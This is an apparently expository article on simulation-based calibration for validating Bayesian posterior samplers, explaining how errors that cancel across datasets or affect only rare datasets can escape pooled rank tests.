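# Simulation-based calibration and sampler errors confined to particular observations

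## How simulation-based calibration tests a posterior sampler

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) checks software that performs Bayesian inference. The user invents parameter values, simulates data from them, runs the software on the data, and checks where each invented value ranks among the posterior samples the software returns. If the software is correct, the invented values land at every rank equally often. Statisticians developed SBC to catch coding errors and algorithms that had not converged. It is now also a routine check on neural networks that perform Bayesian inference.

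### Bayesian inference in one example

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior and a likelihood. The prior p(θ) is a probability distribution over an unknown parameter θ before any data come in. The likelihood p(y | θ) is the probability of data y for each value of θ. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution of θ in the light of y:

p(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y | θ) / p(y), where p(y) = ∫ p(θ) p(y | θ) dθ.

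For a fixed dataset, the denominator p(y) is a single number, usually called the evidence. As a function of y, it is the prior predictive distribution, the distribution of datasets obtained by drawing parameters from the prior and simulating data from them.

For example, suppose θ ~ N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and y is one noisy measurement of θ, with y given θ ~ N(θ,1). The exact posterior is N(y/2, 1/2), which has a standard deviation of about 0.71 and a mean halfway between the prior mean and the measurement. A measurement of 1.4 therefore gives a posterior centred on 0.7. The prior predictive distribution is N(0,2).

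For most models of scientific interest, the integral for p(y) has no formula, and with many parameters it is impractical to compute numerically. Sometimes the likelihood can't feasibly be computed either. *GenSBI* (Amerio, 2026) describes an example from cosmology, where a simulation starts from a random arrangement of matter and lets gravity act on it. To compute the probability of one observed galaxy catalogue, a cosmologist would have to integrate over every possible starting arrangement, a space with millions of dimensions. Running the simulator forwards is easy by comparison. Analysts therefore use a posterior sampler, a program that takes y and returns draws meant to come from p(θ | y), and they estimate means and intervals from the draws.

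### Two kinds of sampler

The classical kind is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The program takes a random walk through the parameter space. It typically decides whether to accept each step by comparing prior times likelihood at the new and old points, since p(y) cancels. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can say in general how many steps this takes, and each new dataset requires a new walk.

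An amortized sampler does most of its work in advance. It is a neural network q(θ | y) that trains once on simulated pairs of parameters and data, and then returns approximate posterior draws for any new dataset without refitting. Each new set of draws often takes milliseconds, according to *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide by Deistler, Boelts and colleagues. For training, the analyst draws θᵢ from the prior, simulates yᵢ from θᵢ, repeats this n times, and adjusts the network to minimise

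Loss = −(1/n) Σ log q(θᵢ | yᵢ).

The loss is low when the network puts high density on the parameter that produced the data. In *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, Thiele (2026) derives that, with unlimited simulations, the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(θ | y) and q(θ | y), averaged over datasets y from the prior predictive distribution. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two agree. A sufficiently flexible network therefore minimizes the loss by matching the true posterior at every dataset the model can generate.

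In the Gaussian model, suppose the network can only output N(ay, s²) and has to learn a and s. Its average loss, up to a constant, is log s + (1 − 2a + 2a²)/(2s²). The numerator is smallest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, and the loss is then smallest at s² = 1/2. Training thus arrives at the posterior, N(y/2, 1/2), without using it as a target.

Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, explain that each simulated pair contains one exact posterior draw for its own dataset. The analyst gets only one draw per dataset and cannot choose the dataset, so the network interpolates across a great many datasets, which requires the likelihood to vary smoothly with y.

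Real training falls short of the ideal because simulations are limited, networks have limited flexibility, and optimisers stop early. The loss is a poor guide to the resulting error because its lowest possible value is usually unknown. The loss is also an average weighted by p(y), so datasets that the model rarely generates contribute little to it.

### The procedure

An obvious test is to pick a parameter value, simulate one dataset from it, and see whether the sampler recovers the value. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use the same Gaussian model to show how this misleads. Take θ = 0 and suppose the simulation happens to give y = 2.1. The correct posterior is N(1.05, 1/2), which leaves the true value about 1.5 standard deviations from the centre. Now suppose a second program contains a mistake and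 sets both variances in the model to 10. It returns N(1.05, 5), and the true value sits less than half a standard deviation from the centre. The faulty program looks like the better one. (The paper misprints the correct posterior's standard deviation as 0.5, which exaggerates the contrast, but the point stands.)

So a fair test needs many parameter values, and the prior already specifies which values matter and how often. SBC goes as follows.

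1. Draw a parameter θ̃ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset y from the likelihood at θ̃.
3. Run the sampler on y and take L draws, θ₁ to θ_L.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than θ̃. This count is the rank of θ̃, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat the first four steps N times, and test whether the N ranks are uniform over 0 to L.

As an example of one round with L = 9, suppose the prior yields θ̃ = 0.8 and the simulation adds noise of 0.6, so y = 1.4. A correct sampler draws from N(0.7, 1/2) and might return, in sorted order, −0.31, 0.12, 0.36, 0.55, 0.74, 0.93, 1.08, 1.42 and 1.97. Five of these lie below 0.8, so the rank is 5. A sampler with an upward bias of 0.5 would have returned 0.19, 0.62, 0.86 and so on, for a rank of 2. A correct sampler also often produces a rank of 2, so the test has to consider all N ranks together.

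Ranking requires a single number, but most models have more than one parameter. The analyst picks a test quantity, which is a number computed from the parameters and possibly the data, and ranks its value at θ̃ among its values at the draws. In practice, analysts have mostly run the check on each parameter in turn. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, extended the method to test quantities that depend on the data and to those that can tie. When draws tie with θ̃, the procedure picks θ̃'s rank at random from the tied positions.

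### Why a correct sampler gives uniform ranks

The proof consists of writing one joint distribution in two ways. The first two steps of SBC produce pairs from p(θ̃) p(y | θ̃), which by Bayes' theorem equals p(y) p(θ̃ | y). Drawing y from the prior predictive distribution and then θ̃ from the true posterior for that y would therefore give pairs with the same distribution. So given y, the generating parameter is an exact posterior draw, even in models where nobody can compute the posterior. The same fact makes amortized training possible.

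If the sampler is correct and its draws are independent, then for any fixed y, the values θ̃, θ₁, …, θ_L are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. Each possible rank of θ̃ therefore has probability 1/(L + 1). With L = 9, for example, each rank should occur a tenth of the time. Because this holds at each y, it also holds for ranks pooled over all the simulated datasets. However, uniform pooled ranks do not show that the sampler is correct, because a wrong sampler can produce them too.

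Thiele describes simulation-based calibration as a guessing game in which the true parameter is mixed in with the sampler's draws and a player tries to pick it out. If the sampler is correct, no strategy beats chance. Every strategy amounts to sorting the candidates in some way and choosing a fixed position in the order, so if the true parameter lands at one rank too often, a player can beat chance by choosing that rank.

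The manual for Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian modelling, describes the same property in terms of intervals in its chapter *Simulation-Based Calibration*. An 80% posterior interval should contain the true parameter 80% of the time. Uniform ranks mean that intervals of every size contain the true parameter as often as they should.

Successive MCMC draws are not independent, so they tend to fall together on one side of θ̃. This makes ranks of 0 and L too common even when the algorithm is sound. Talts and colleagues address this by thinning the chain. They estimate how many independent draws it is equivalent to and keep only about that many, evenly spaced.

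### Reading the ranks

The shape of a non-uniform histogram helps identify the sampler's error. In the Gaussian model, the size of each effect is easy to calculate because θ̃ − y/2 has the distribution N(0, 1/2) for every y. The table gives the share of ranks in three parts of the range for large L.

| Sampler's output | Lowest tenth | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
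| N(y/2, 1/2), correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | flat |
| N(y/2, 1/8), half the correct standard deviation | 26% | 10% | 26% | U-shape |
| N(y/2, 2), twice the correct standard deviation | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | hump |
| N(y/2 + 1/2, 1/2), too high by 0.5 | 28% | 16% | 2% | slopes down to the right |

If the sampler's posterior is too narrow, its draws cluster tightly and θ̃ falls outside the cluster too often. If the posterior is too wide, the draws surround θ̃ nearly every time. If it sits too high, few draws fall below θ̃, so the ranks are low. This last direction is easy to reverse, as the tutorial for sbi, a Python library for neural inference, does in its summary.

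The tutorial's experiments start from a network trained on a two-parameter Gaussian problem, with 200 simulated datasets and 1,000 draws for each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and the uniform distribution, gave unremarkable p-values of 0.24 and 0.14 for the two parameters. Shifting every draw by 0.1, about one posterior standard deviation, lowered both p-values below 10⁻²⁹. The test detected errors of width much less clearly. Draws twice as spread out as they should be gave p-values of 0.0005 and 0.017, and draws half as spread out gave 0.019 and 0.047. Part of the difference arises because a shift of a full standard deviation is a large error, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also weak near the ends of the range, where a U-shape shows most.

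Analysts more often judge the ranks by eye. To help with this, Talts and colleagues draw a grey band across the histogram, wide enough that a correct sampler would put only one bar in a hundred outside it. When N is small, they merge neighbouring ranks until the expected count in each bin is about 20. The result can depend on the number of bins. In *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021) plotted the same 250 values with 20 bins and with 50. Every bar stayed inside its interval with 20 bins, but some fell outside with 50.

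Säilynoja and colleagues avoid bins by using the empirical distribution function F(z), the fraction of ranks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that are no larger than z. If the ranks are uniform, F should follow the diagonal, and at any single point z the count N·F(z), where N is the number of ranks, has a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability z. This gives a 95% interval at each point. But because the curve is checked at many points, a uniform sample will fall outside at least one of these intervals far more than 5% of the time. To correct for this, they simulate many uniform samples, find the tightest band that contains each sample's entire curve, and then choose the band that fully contains 95% of the curves. A set of ranks fails the test at the 5% level if its curve leaves this simultaneous band at any point.

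Plotting the difference F(z) − z makes the results easier to read. A sampler whose draws are too high produces an arch above zero. A sampler whose draws are too narrowly spread produces a curve that is above zero in the left half and below zero in the right half.

Säilynoja and colleagues applied the test to the "eight schools" model, a textbook analysis of coaching programmes in eight schools. In one way of writing the model, the posterior has a narrow funnel at small values of τ, the spread between schools, and MCMC has difficulty entering it. They drew 500 values of τ from the prior and ranked each among 150 thinned posterior draws. The ranks were skewed towards small values and the curve left the band, as expected when a chain misses the funnel and returns values of τ that are too large.

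Talts and colleagues had already found that the curve can show errors that are not visible in a histogram. They tested INLA, a fast approximation method, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, using 1,000 simulated datasets. Every bar of the histogram lay inside its grey band, but the distribution function showed a small excess of low ranks, which they traced to the method's difficulty with counts close to zero.

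As Modrák and colleagues stress, a failed test shows only that the code that simulates the data, the code that states the model, and the sampling algorithm disagree, not which of them is at fault. SBC also uses no real data, so a sampler that handles the model perfectly will pass even if the model describes the world badly.

### From debugging tool to standard check

Testing a sampler against its own model goes back at least to *Getting it right* (Geweke, 2004), which compares two ways of simulating parameters and data together. One draws parameters from the prior and then data from the parameters, while the other alternates between the sampler under test and the data simulator. If the sampler is correct, both produce the same averages. Geweke used this comparison to find and correct errors in two published articles. However, the tester has to modify the sampler to accept new data at every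 step, which is impossible with a closed program.

In *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006) ran the unmodified program on many simulated datasets. For each dataset, they recorded the posterior quantile of the true parameter, which is the fraction of draws below it. In one trial, they deliberately made a sampler for grouped data use the total sample size instead of each group's size. Twenty simulated datasets were enough to make every test statistic extreme.

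Their theorem, however, holds only as the number of draws goes to infinity. With L draws the quantile can take only L + 1 values, and when it equals 0 or 1 the formula in their test gives infinity. One of the developers of SBC wrote in a blog post, *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018), that the result was "not actually applicable for sample-based inference". That is a little harsh on a result that is correct in the limit, but when Talts and colleagues applied the 2006 procedure to a linear regression that Stan is known to fit accurately, the histogram suggested serious faults. They instead kept the rank as a whole number and compared it with a discrete uniform distribution, which is exact for any L.

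Geweke's check relies on the fact that the average of the true posteriors over simulated datasets equals the prior. SBC compares θ̃ with the sampler's draws for the same dataset before pooling across datasets. Modrák and colleagues note that the two checks are sensitive to different faults and that the literature often confuses them.

For MCMC, the main objection to SBC has always been the amount of computation. An analyst who wants one posterior has to compute N others first, and some of the examples in the 2018 paper took hours on computing clusters. An amortized sampler removes this objection, since each extra posterior takes only one more pass through a trained network. Checking is also more important because a neural network is a black box. The exception is sequential training, which concentrates the simulations around one observed dataset. Thiele notes that the standard calibration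 tests do not apply directly there, since they need test data from the same distribution as the training data.

*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which presents one of the main software packages, calls amortized inference "the emerging default choice" in simulation-based work. SBC has spread along with it and is built into Amerio's library. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) describes a typical recent use, in which astronomers trained a network to infer 16 parameters of pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. They ran SBC on 4,999 simulated systems, saw no strong structure in any of the 16 histograms, and took this as a sign that the network's output was statistically consistent with the exact posterior. The ranks support that conclusion for the 4,999 systems taken together, but a pooled histogram doesn't show which system produced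 which rank.

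## What uniform ranks leave open: errors that cancel across datasets

A sampler can return the wrong posterior for every dataset and still produce perfectly uniform ranks. This happens when an excess of low ranks on some datasets cancels an excess of high ranks on others. Such samplers are easy to write down, and one that ignores the data also occurs in practice.

### Average calibration and conditional correctness

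Take a test quantity f, such as a single parameter, and a dataset y. Let F(s | y) be the true posterior probability that f is at most s, and let G(s | y) be the same probability under the sampler. When the number of draws L is large, the rank of the generating parameter θ̃ divided by L is close to u = G(f(θ̃) | y), the share of the sampler's distribution that lies below the true value. This scaled rank runs from 0 to 1. Given y, θ̃ is an exact posterior draw, so if f has no ties, the probability that u is at most x is

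R(x | y) = F(G⁻¹(x | y) | y).

A sampler has average calibration for f if

∫ R(x | y) p(y) dy = x for every x between 0 and 1.

SBC tests this condition. Conditional correctness means that the sampler's output equals the true posterior, either at every dataset or at one named dataset. Where it holds, R(x | y) = x. Conditional correctness at every dataset implies average calibration, but the converse is false because average calibration fixes only the integral for each x, and many different functions of y have the same integral.

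Modrák and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves in a model with only two possible datasets. The parameter θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and y is one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. Heads and tails are equally likely overall, so the condition becomes R(x | heads) + R(x | tails) = 2x. A tester can choose the sampler's output for tails almost freely, then solve for an output for heads that satisfies the equation.

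But no tenth of the range can hold more than a fifth of the ranks from tails, because the pooled histogram would then be too high there even if heads contributed nothing. More generally, if a group of datasets has prior predictive probability m, the share of its ranks in any part of the range can be at most 1/m times what it would be under a uniform distribution. This hardly restricts small groups. If a group makes up 1% of datasets, all its ranks can fall in the lowest hundredth of the range, and the pooled ranks are still uniform if the ranks from the other datasets are uniform over the rest.

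A sampler with the wrong distribution of f can still produce uniform pooled ranks, but only if its rank deviations on some datasets cancel those on others (Modrák and colleagues, Theorem 5). This is because the ranks at any given dataset are uniform exactly when the sampler's distribution of f is correct there.

The distinction between average and single-case checks applies to approximate inference in general. In *Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors*, Rendsburg, Kristiadi and colleagues (2022) separate diagnostics for one fixed observation from diagnostics for a method's average behaviour. They point out that an approximation may be good on particular observations and bad on average, or the reverse.

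### A sampler that ignores the data

Suppose a sampler ignores the data and always returns draws from the prior. The generating parameter θ̃ is also a draw from the prior, independent of the sampler's draws, so it is equally likely to have any rank among them. This holds for every test quantity that depends only on the parameters.

The output can still be badly wrong. In the Gaussian model, a measurement of 2 gives a true posterior of N(1, 1/2), but the sampler returns the prior, N(0, 1). Among simulated datasets with y near 2, θ̃ is positive about 92% of the time, so about 92% of the ranks fall in the upper half of the range. Near y = −2, about 92% fall in the lower half.

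An approximate method that learns nothing from the data makes errors that cancel across datasets. Modrák raised the problem on the Stan users' forum, in a thread titled *SBC doesn't guard against ignoring (some) data/parameters*, and much of the literature came to treat it as a permanent limitation of SBC. Dax and colleagues still write that a model returning the prior "would perfectly pass any joint calibration test". This is true of the tests they describe, which rank functions of the parameters alone, but SBC can also use test quantities that depend on the data, and these can detect the failure.

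Theorem 7 of Modrák and colleagues extends the result to samplers that use only part of the data. If a sampler reduces y to a summary t(y) and returns the exact posterior given that summary, it passes SBC for every test quantity that depends on the data only through t(y). When the summary is a constant, the sampler returns the prior. Less extreme cases include a program that skips one data point or rounds every value to an integer.

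The theorem matters for amortized samplers because many of them contain a network that compresses the data to a short summary. If the compression loses information and the rest of the sampler is perfect, the output is an average of the true posteriors over all datasets with the same summary. Test quantities that depend only on the parameters cannot detect this loss of information.

However, a correct sampler can also produce output close to the prior. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fits a model of choice under uncertainty in which the data only weakly inform the parameters for beliefs and utilities. SBC still passes for each parameter, as it should when the sampler is correct, because the true posterior is itself wide. Flat rank histograms therefore don't show that the data were informative.

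### A sampler whose bias follows the sign of the measurement

Cancellation can also hide errors in a sampler that does use the data. In the Gaussian model, let F be the true posterior distribution function at the measurement y, and let V be a random number uniform between 0 and 1. A correct sampler could return F⁻¹(V). Consider one that returns

F⁻¹(2V − V²) when y > 0, and F⁻¹(V²) when y < 0.

The draws are too high for positive measurements, because 2V − V² is larger than V, and too low for negative ones, because V² is smaller than V. The median draw has V = 1/2. For positive y, it falls at the 75th percentile of the true posterior, about 0.48 above the true median, and for negative y it is too low by the same amount. For a measurement of 1.4, the median should be 0.70, but the sampler gives 1.18.

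To find the ranks, let T = F(θ̃) be the position of the generating parameter within the true posterior. Given y, T is uniform between 0 and 1. For positive y, the share of the sampler's draws below θ̃ is u = 1 − √(1 − T), which is at most x when T is at most 2x − x². So R(x | y) = 2x − x². For negative y, u = √T and R(x | y) = x². Positive and negative measurements are equally likely, and the pooled distribution is therefore

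½(2x − x²) + ½x² = x.

The pooled ranks are exactly uniform. This calculation is for the limit of a large number of draws, L, but Modrák and colleagues prove that ranks uniform in that limit are also uniform for every finite L.

The table compares this sampler with the one that returns the prior and a simpler one that shifts the correct posterior 0.5 away from zero. The entries are the shares of ranks in the lowest and highest tenths of the range.

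| Sampler | y < 0: lowest, highest | y > 0: lowest, highest | All datasets: lowest, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% |
| Returns the prior | 19%, 1% | 1%, 19% | 10%, 10% |
| Sign-dependent bias, as above | 1%, 19% | 19%, 1% | 10%, 10% |
| Plain shift of 0.5 away from zero | 2%, 28% | 28%, 2% | 15%, 15% |

Interval coverage does not reveal the sign-dependent sampler's error either. Its central 90% interval contains θ̃ exactly 90% of the time, even among positive measurements alone. But for these measurements, θ̃ lies below the interval in 9.75% of cases and above it in 0.25%, whereas a correct sampler would have 5% on each side.

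Rendsburg and colleagues interpret such a sampler by dividing its output by the likelihood to find the prior under which that output would be the exact posterior. For the sign-dependent sampler, this implied prior puts more weight on high values of θ when the measurement is positive and on low values when it is negative, so the sampler is in effect doing exact Bayesian inference with a prior chosen after the data came in.

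The plain shift in the last row does not cancel. Upward shifts produce too many very low ranks and downward shifts too many very high ones, which together leave a U-shape. In 200 simulations, about 61 ranks would fall in the two outer tenths, compared with 40, give or take 6, for a correct sampler. Modrák and colleagues gave each simulated dataset in one case study its own small random bias, as likely to be up as down, and every quantity they monitored eventually showed the problem.

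Replying to a reader of his blog post *Simulation-based calibration checking (SBC) is stronger than you thought!*, Modrák (2022) argues that a huge overestimate on one dataset and a huge underestimate on another do not cancel, because each contributes an extreme rank. This is true when the error shifts all the draws. But ranks depend on order, not distance, so very large errors can cancel if they affect only some of the draws. Suppose half the draws come from the true posterior and the other half are a nonsensical +1000 when y is positive and −1000 when y is negative. The ranks are then spread evenly over the lower half of the range when y is positive and over the upper half when y is negative, so the pooled histogram is flat.

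### Test quantities that depend on the data

SBC can expose both kinds of fault if the tester ranks something other than θ. For the sign-dependent sampler, a suitable test quantity is θ when y is positive and −θ when y is negative. Changing the sign reverses the order of the draws, so the surplus of high ranks from negative measurements becomes a surplus of low ranks. The ranks in both halves now have the cumulative distribution 2x − x², so 19% of the pooled ranks fall in the lowest tenth and 1% in the highest. The largest gap from the uniform cumulative distribution is 0.25. With 50 simulations, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects at the 5% level when the gap is more than about 0.19, so a few dozen simulations are often enough.

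Modrák and colleagues present this sign flip as a general method. Unlike splitting the datasets into groups, it keeps every simulation in a single test. However, the tester has to guess which feature of the data the errors vary with.

For the sampler that returns the prior, the natural test quantity is the likelihood p(y | θ), because the parameter that generated the data tends to fit them better than an unrelated draw from the prior. In the Gaussian model, on average about 70% of the sampler's draws have a lower likelihood than θ̃, compared with 50% for a correct sampler. The ranks concentrate at the high end whether y is positive or negative.

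Theorem 6 of Modrák and colleagues identifies a test quantity that exposes every fault, the density ratio

g(θ, y) = p(θ | y) / q(θ | y),

where q is the density of the sampler's output. A sampler passes SBC for g if and only if it matches the true posterior everywhere, except possibly on a set of probability zero.

This is because errors in g always go in the same direction. The sampler produces too many draws where q is too high, which is where g is below 1, and too few where q is too low, which is where g is above 1. Its draws therefore tend to have lower values of g than true posterior draws, and θ̃ tends to rank too high. Formally, for any threshold s, the probability that g is at most s is at least as large under q as under the true posterior, so R(x | y) ≤ x at every dataset. An average of quantities that are all at most x can equal x only if nearly all of them equal x, so errors at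 different datasets cannot cancel.

When q is the prior, the density ratio g equals p(y | θ)/p(y). Within one dataset p(y) is constant, so ranking by g is the same as ranking by the likelihood. For the sign-dependent sampler, g is 2√(1 − F(θ | y)) when y is positive and 2√F(θ | y) when y is negative. It falls with θ in the first case and rises in the second, so it orders the draws exactly as the sign flip does, but in reverse. Modrák and colleagues prove in Theorem 8 that a strictly increasing transformation leaves the ranks unchanged, and that a strictly decreasing one applied at every dataset, like this reversal, does not change the outcome of the test.

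In practice the ratio is rarely available. Modrák and colleagues note that it depends on the particular program under test and requires the correct posterior density, and anyone who had that density could compare it with q directly. Amortized samplers can be an exception, because many of these networks can compute their own density q(θ | y). If the likelihood is also computable, then p(θ)p(y | θ)/q(θ | y) differs from g only by the factor p(y), which does not change the ranks, so a tester can use it in place of g. But when the likelihood has no computable form, as in many of the problems for which people build these samplers, neither the ratio nor the likelihood is available.

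No fixed list of other quantities has the same guarantee. Modrák writes that ruling out every fault could in theory take infinitely many quantities, though checking a few in addition to the individual parameters seems to be enough in practice. Longer lists also produce more false alarms. Replying to a reader who raised this, Modrák argues that a missed bug is worse than a false alarm, which at worst leads to extra checking and a larger run, where it disappears. *SBC a new R package for simulation based calibration of Bayesian models* (2022) quotes a warning from the package's documentation: "absence of failures does not imply correctness".

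### How many simulations the added quantities need

Modrák and colleagues measured how quickly different test quantities reveal known sampler faults. Their model has two unknown means with a correlation of 0.8, and the data are a few noisy observations of the pair. The posterior has an exact formula, so they could build samplers with chosen faults. As simulations accumulated, they tracked whether they could reject uniformity of each quantity's ranks at the 5% level. In all five cases below, the ranks of the individual parameters are uniform, so testing them can't reveal the fault.

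| Fault | What exposed it | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the prior | All the likelihood quantities | A handful |
| Ignores one of 3 observations | Joint likelihood; likelihood of the ignored observation | About 20 |
| Ignores one of 20 observations | Likelihood of the ignored observation | Relatively few; the joint likelihood showed little after 1,000 |
| Correct for each mean, but with no correlation between them | Joint likelihood soonest; also the sum, difference and product of the means | Fewer than 250 |
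| Opposite errors for positive and negative data | Absolute value of a mean | Fewer than 500; the joint likelihood needed many more |

In the third row, leaving out one observation in twenty barely changes the posterior, so a general-purpose quantity like the joint likelihood barely changes either. A tester may never notice the fault unless they already suspect that particular observation, in which case they can find it quickly.

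The sampler that misses the correlation is correct for each mean separately at every dataset, so no errors are cancelling across datasets. Splitting the simulations by the data and checking each mean separately would not reveal the error. It lies in how the two parameters vary together, and only a quantity that combines them can detect it. A sampler can therefore be correct for every single parameter at every dataset and still not draw from the correct posterior.

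The sampler in the last row resembles the sign-dependent sampler. The median draw is at the 75th percentile of the true posterior when the average observation is positive and at the 25th when it is negative. The absolute value detects these errors because both push the draws away from zero. The joint likelihood is slower to detect them, and the Gaussian model suggests why. The bias moves the draws towards a measurement that is far from zero, which raises their likelihood, but moves them past a measurement that is near zero, which lowers it. These effects partly cancel, this time between large and small measurements.

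Modrák and colleagues recommend checking the individual parameters and the joint likelihood by default, plus a few other quantities where the analyst has a specific concern. They do not claim that the likelihood is enough for every problem. In a real example from the Stan forum, a wrong exponent in a hand-derived formula slightly biased the results for a set of ordered proportions. The error showed up first in the smallest proportion and the prior density, and only later in the likelihood, because the mistake was in the part of the program that encodes the prior.

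### The data-averaged posterior is a different check

Geweke's comparison rests on the data-averaged check, which asks whether the sampler's posteriors, averaged over simulated datasets, give back the prior:

∫ q(θ | y) p(y) dy = p(θ).

Modrák admits to having confused this condition with SBC until a couple of months before writing the blog post.

The coin-toss model shows that SBC can detect an error that the data-averaged check misses. The true posterior density is 2θ after heads and 2(1 − θ) after tails. Modrák and colleagues consider a sampler that swaps the two, so that heads counts as evidence for a low θ. The two densities still average to 1 when swapped, so the sampler passes the data-averaged check exactly. However, its SBC ranks have a pronounced U-shape, with 27% in the lowest tenth and 27% in the highest.

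The sign-dependent sampler fails in the opposite way. It passes SBC for θ, but comparing variances would reveal its error. It pushes every posterior away from zero, so its draws pooled across datasets have a standard deviation of about 1.4, while the prior's is 1.

Modrák and colleagues also correct a published claim that SBC cannot detect a sampler that returns an equal mix of prior and posterior draws. In the coin-toss model, this sampler passes the data-averaged check but fails SBC. The deviation from uniform ranks is small, however. The lowest tenth of the range contains about 8% of the ranks instead of 10%, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need several thousand simulations to detect this reliably.

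SBC is the stronger check in one respect. Modrák and colleagues cite a proof by Cockayne and colleagues that any sampler passing SBC for every function of the parameters also has the correct data-averaged posterior. The sign-dependent sampler must therefore fail SBC for some function of θ alone, such as its absolute value. The sampler that returns the prior passes both checks for all functions of θ alone, so only a quantity that involves the data can reveal its error.

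### Whether the remaining counterexamples are contrived

Modrák and colleagues looked for incorrect samplers that would pass SBC and could result from an honest mistake. Apart from samplers that ignored data or missed correlations, they found hardly any. They conclude, on evidence they call anecdotal, that as testers check more quantities, the faults that go undetected become contrived, hard to construct and unlikely to result from a bug in the model or the algorithm.

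The argument is persuasive for hand-written code. A typical bug applies the same wrong formula to every dataset, and nothing in it would make the errors for positive data cancel those for negative data at every rank, as they were designed to do in the case study with opposite errors.

The argument is weaker for trained networks. Their errors come from fitting a flexible function to a limited number of simulations, so experience with coding mistakes is of little use in predicting the pattern of these errors. Separate evidence is needed on whether training can produce errors that cancel. The recommended safeguard may also be unavailable, since the joint likelihood is often impossible to compute. Testers can still rank quantities that combine parameters with features of the data, such as θ multiplied by the average observation, but they then have to choose the right features.

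An analyst can also produce cancellation by accident, by recalibrating a sampler with its pooled ranks. For example, the plain shift of 0.5 away from zero gives a U-shaped histogram, so an analyst might conclude that the posteriors are too narrow and stretch them until the histogram is flat. If the analyst does this by applying the pooled distribution of the ranks to the sampler's distribution function, the result for positive y is an equal mixture of N(y/2, 1/2), which is the correct posterior, and N(y/2 + 1, 1/2). The pooled ranks are now exactly uniform, but the median is still 0.5 too high. Dax and colleagues describe a similar adjustment as a common repair for classifiers, but in a sampler it hides the error without correcting it.

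The argument also doesn't cover a sampler designed to pass. Modrák and colleagues prove that if no test quantity on a list distinguishes between two groups of datasets whose likelihoods differ, some wrong sampler passes every test on the list. Anyone who knows the list can look for such a gap, and if the list contains only θ, the two-line formula for the sign-dependent sampler is enough to pass. An error confined to very rare datasets is even easier to hide, because it barely changes the pooled ranks when nothing offsets it.

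## How rare an error can be before the pooled test misses it

A sampler can be badly wrong on a small share of datasets and still pass SBC, because a few distorted ranks are hard to detect among many correct ones. This is dilution, which, unlike cancellation, needs no second error to offset the first. If B is the failing set, the datasets on which the sampler is wrong, then dilution depends mainly on the mass of B, its prior predictive probability ε.

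In the Gaussian model, for example, measurements above 3.29 make up 1% of simulated datasets. Suppose a sampler returns the exact posterior for every measurement up to 3.29 and nonsense above it. In an SBC run with 1,000 datasets, about ten will have measurements above 3.29, and the other 990 will have uniform ranks.

### The pooled ranks as a mixture

Let H(x) be the probability that the scaled rank u is at most x when the dataset lies in B. Outside B the sampler is exact, so the ranks there are uniform. Pooling the two gives

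P(u ≤ x) = (1 − ε)x + εH(x) = x + ε(H(x) − x).

H(x) and x both lie between 0 and 1, so the pooled distribution differs from the uniform one by at most ε, however wrong the sampler is on B. The difference is close to ε only if nearly all the ranks from B fall near the same end of their range.

Most errors produce a smaller gap. If the sampler shifts a normal posterior by d posterior standard deviations on B, the largest value of |H(x) − x| is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 0.38 for a shift of one standard deviation, 0.5 for a shift of 1.35 and 0.87 for a shift of three. If the posterior has the right centre but a spread that is far too large or too small, the gap is at most 0.5, because the ranks gather in the middle or split evenly between the ends.

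Even a correct sampler produces a gap by chance. For large N, the probability that its largest gap exceeds c/√N is about 2exp(−2c²). Setting this to 5% gives c = 1.36, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects when the largest gap exceeds 1.36/√N.

With N = 1,000, the threshold is 0.043. A sampler that fails completely on 1% of datasets adds a gap of at most 0.01, less than a quarter of the threshold. If all its ranks on those datasets are at the bottom of the range, the test rejects it about 7% of the time, compared with 5% for a correct sampler.

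If the error is half that size, with |H(x) − x| reaching 0.5, the pooled gap is 0.005. The threshold falls to 0.005 only at about 74,000 simulated datasets, and even then the test misses the error in nearly half of all runs. The number of datasets required grows as 1/ε², so an error ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many.

### Tests that look at the extreme ranks

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test applies the same threshold across the whole range, although chance variation is much smaller near the ends than in the middle. A test that allows for this can be far better at detecting errors from the same ranks.

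Suppose that for every dataset in B, all the sampler's draws lie above the true parameter, so the rank is 0. With L = 999 draws per dataset, a correct sampler produces a rank of 0 once in 1,000 datasets on average. The faulty sampler produces it with probability 0.99/1,000 + 0.01, or about 11 times in 1,000 datasets. The probability that a correct sampler would produce 11 or more ranks of 0 in 1,000 datasets is about one in a hundred million.

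The simultaneous band of Säilynoja and colleagues uses this information because it compares the count at each point with that point's own binomial distribution. Modrák and colleagues reduce the same comparison to a single number, the binomial probability at the most extreme point of the curve, and describe it as typically more sensitive than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov or chi-squared tests. Here, even a very strict correction that divides the 5% significance level equally among 1,000 points rejects once eight ranks of 0 appear.

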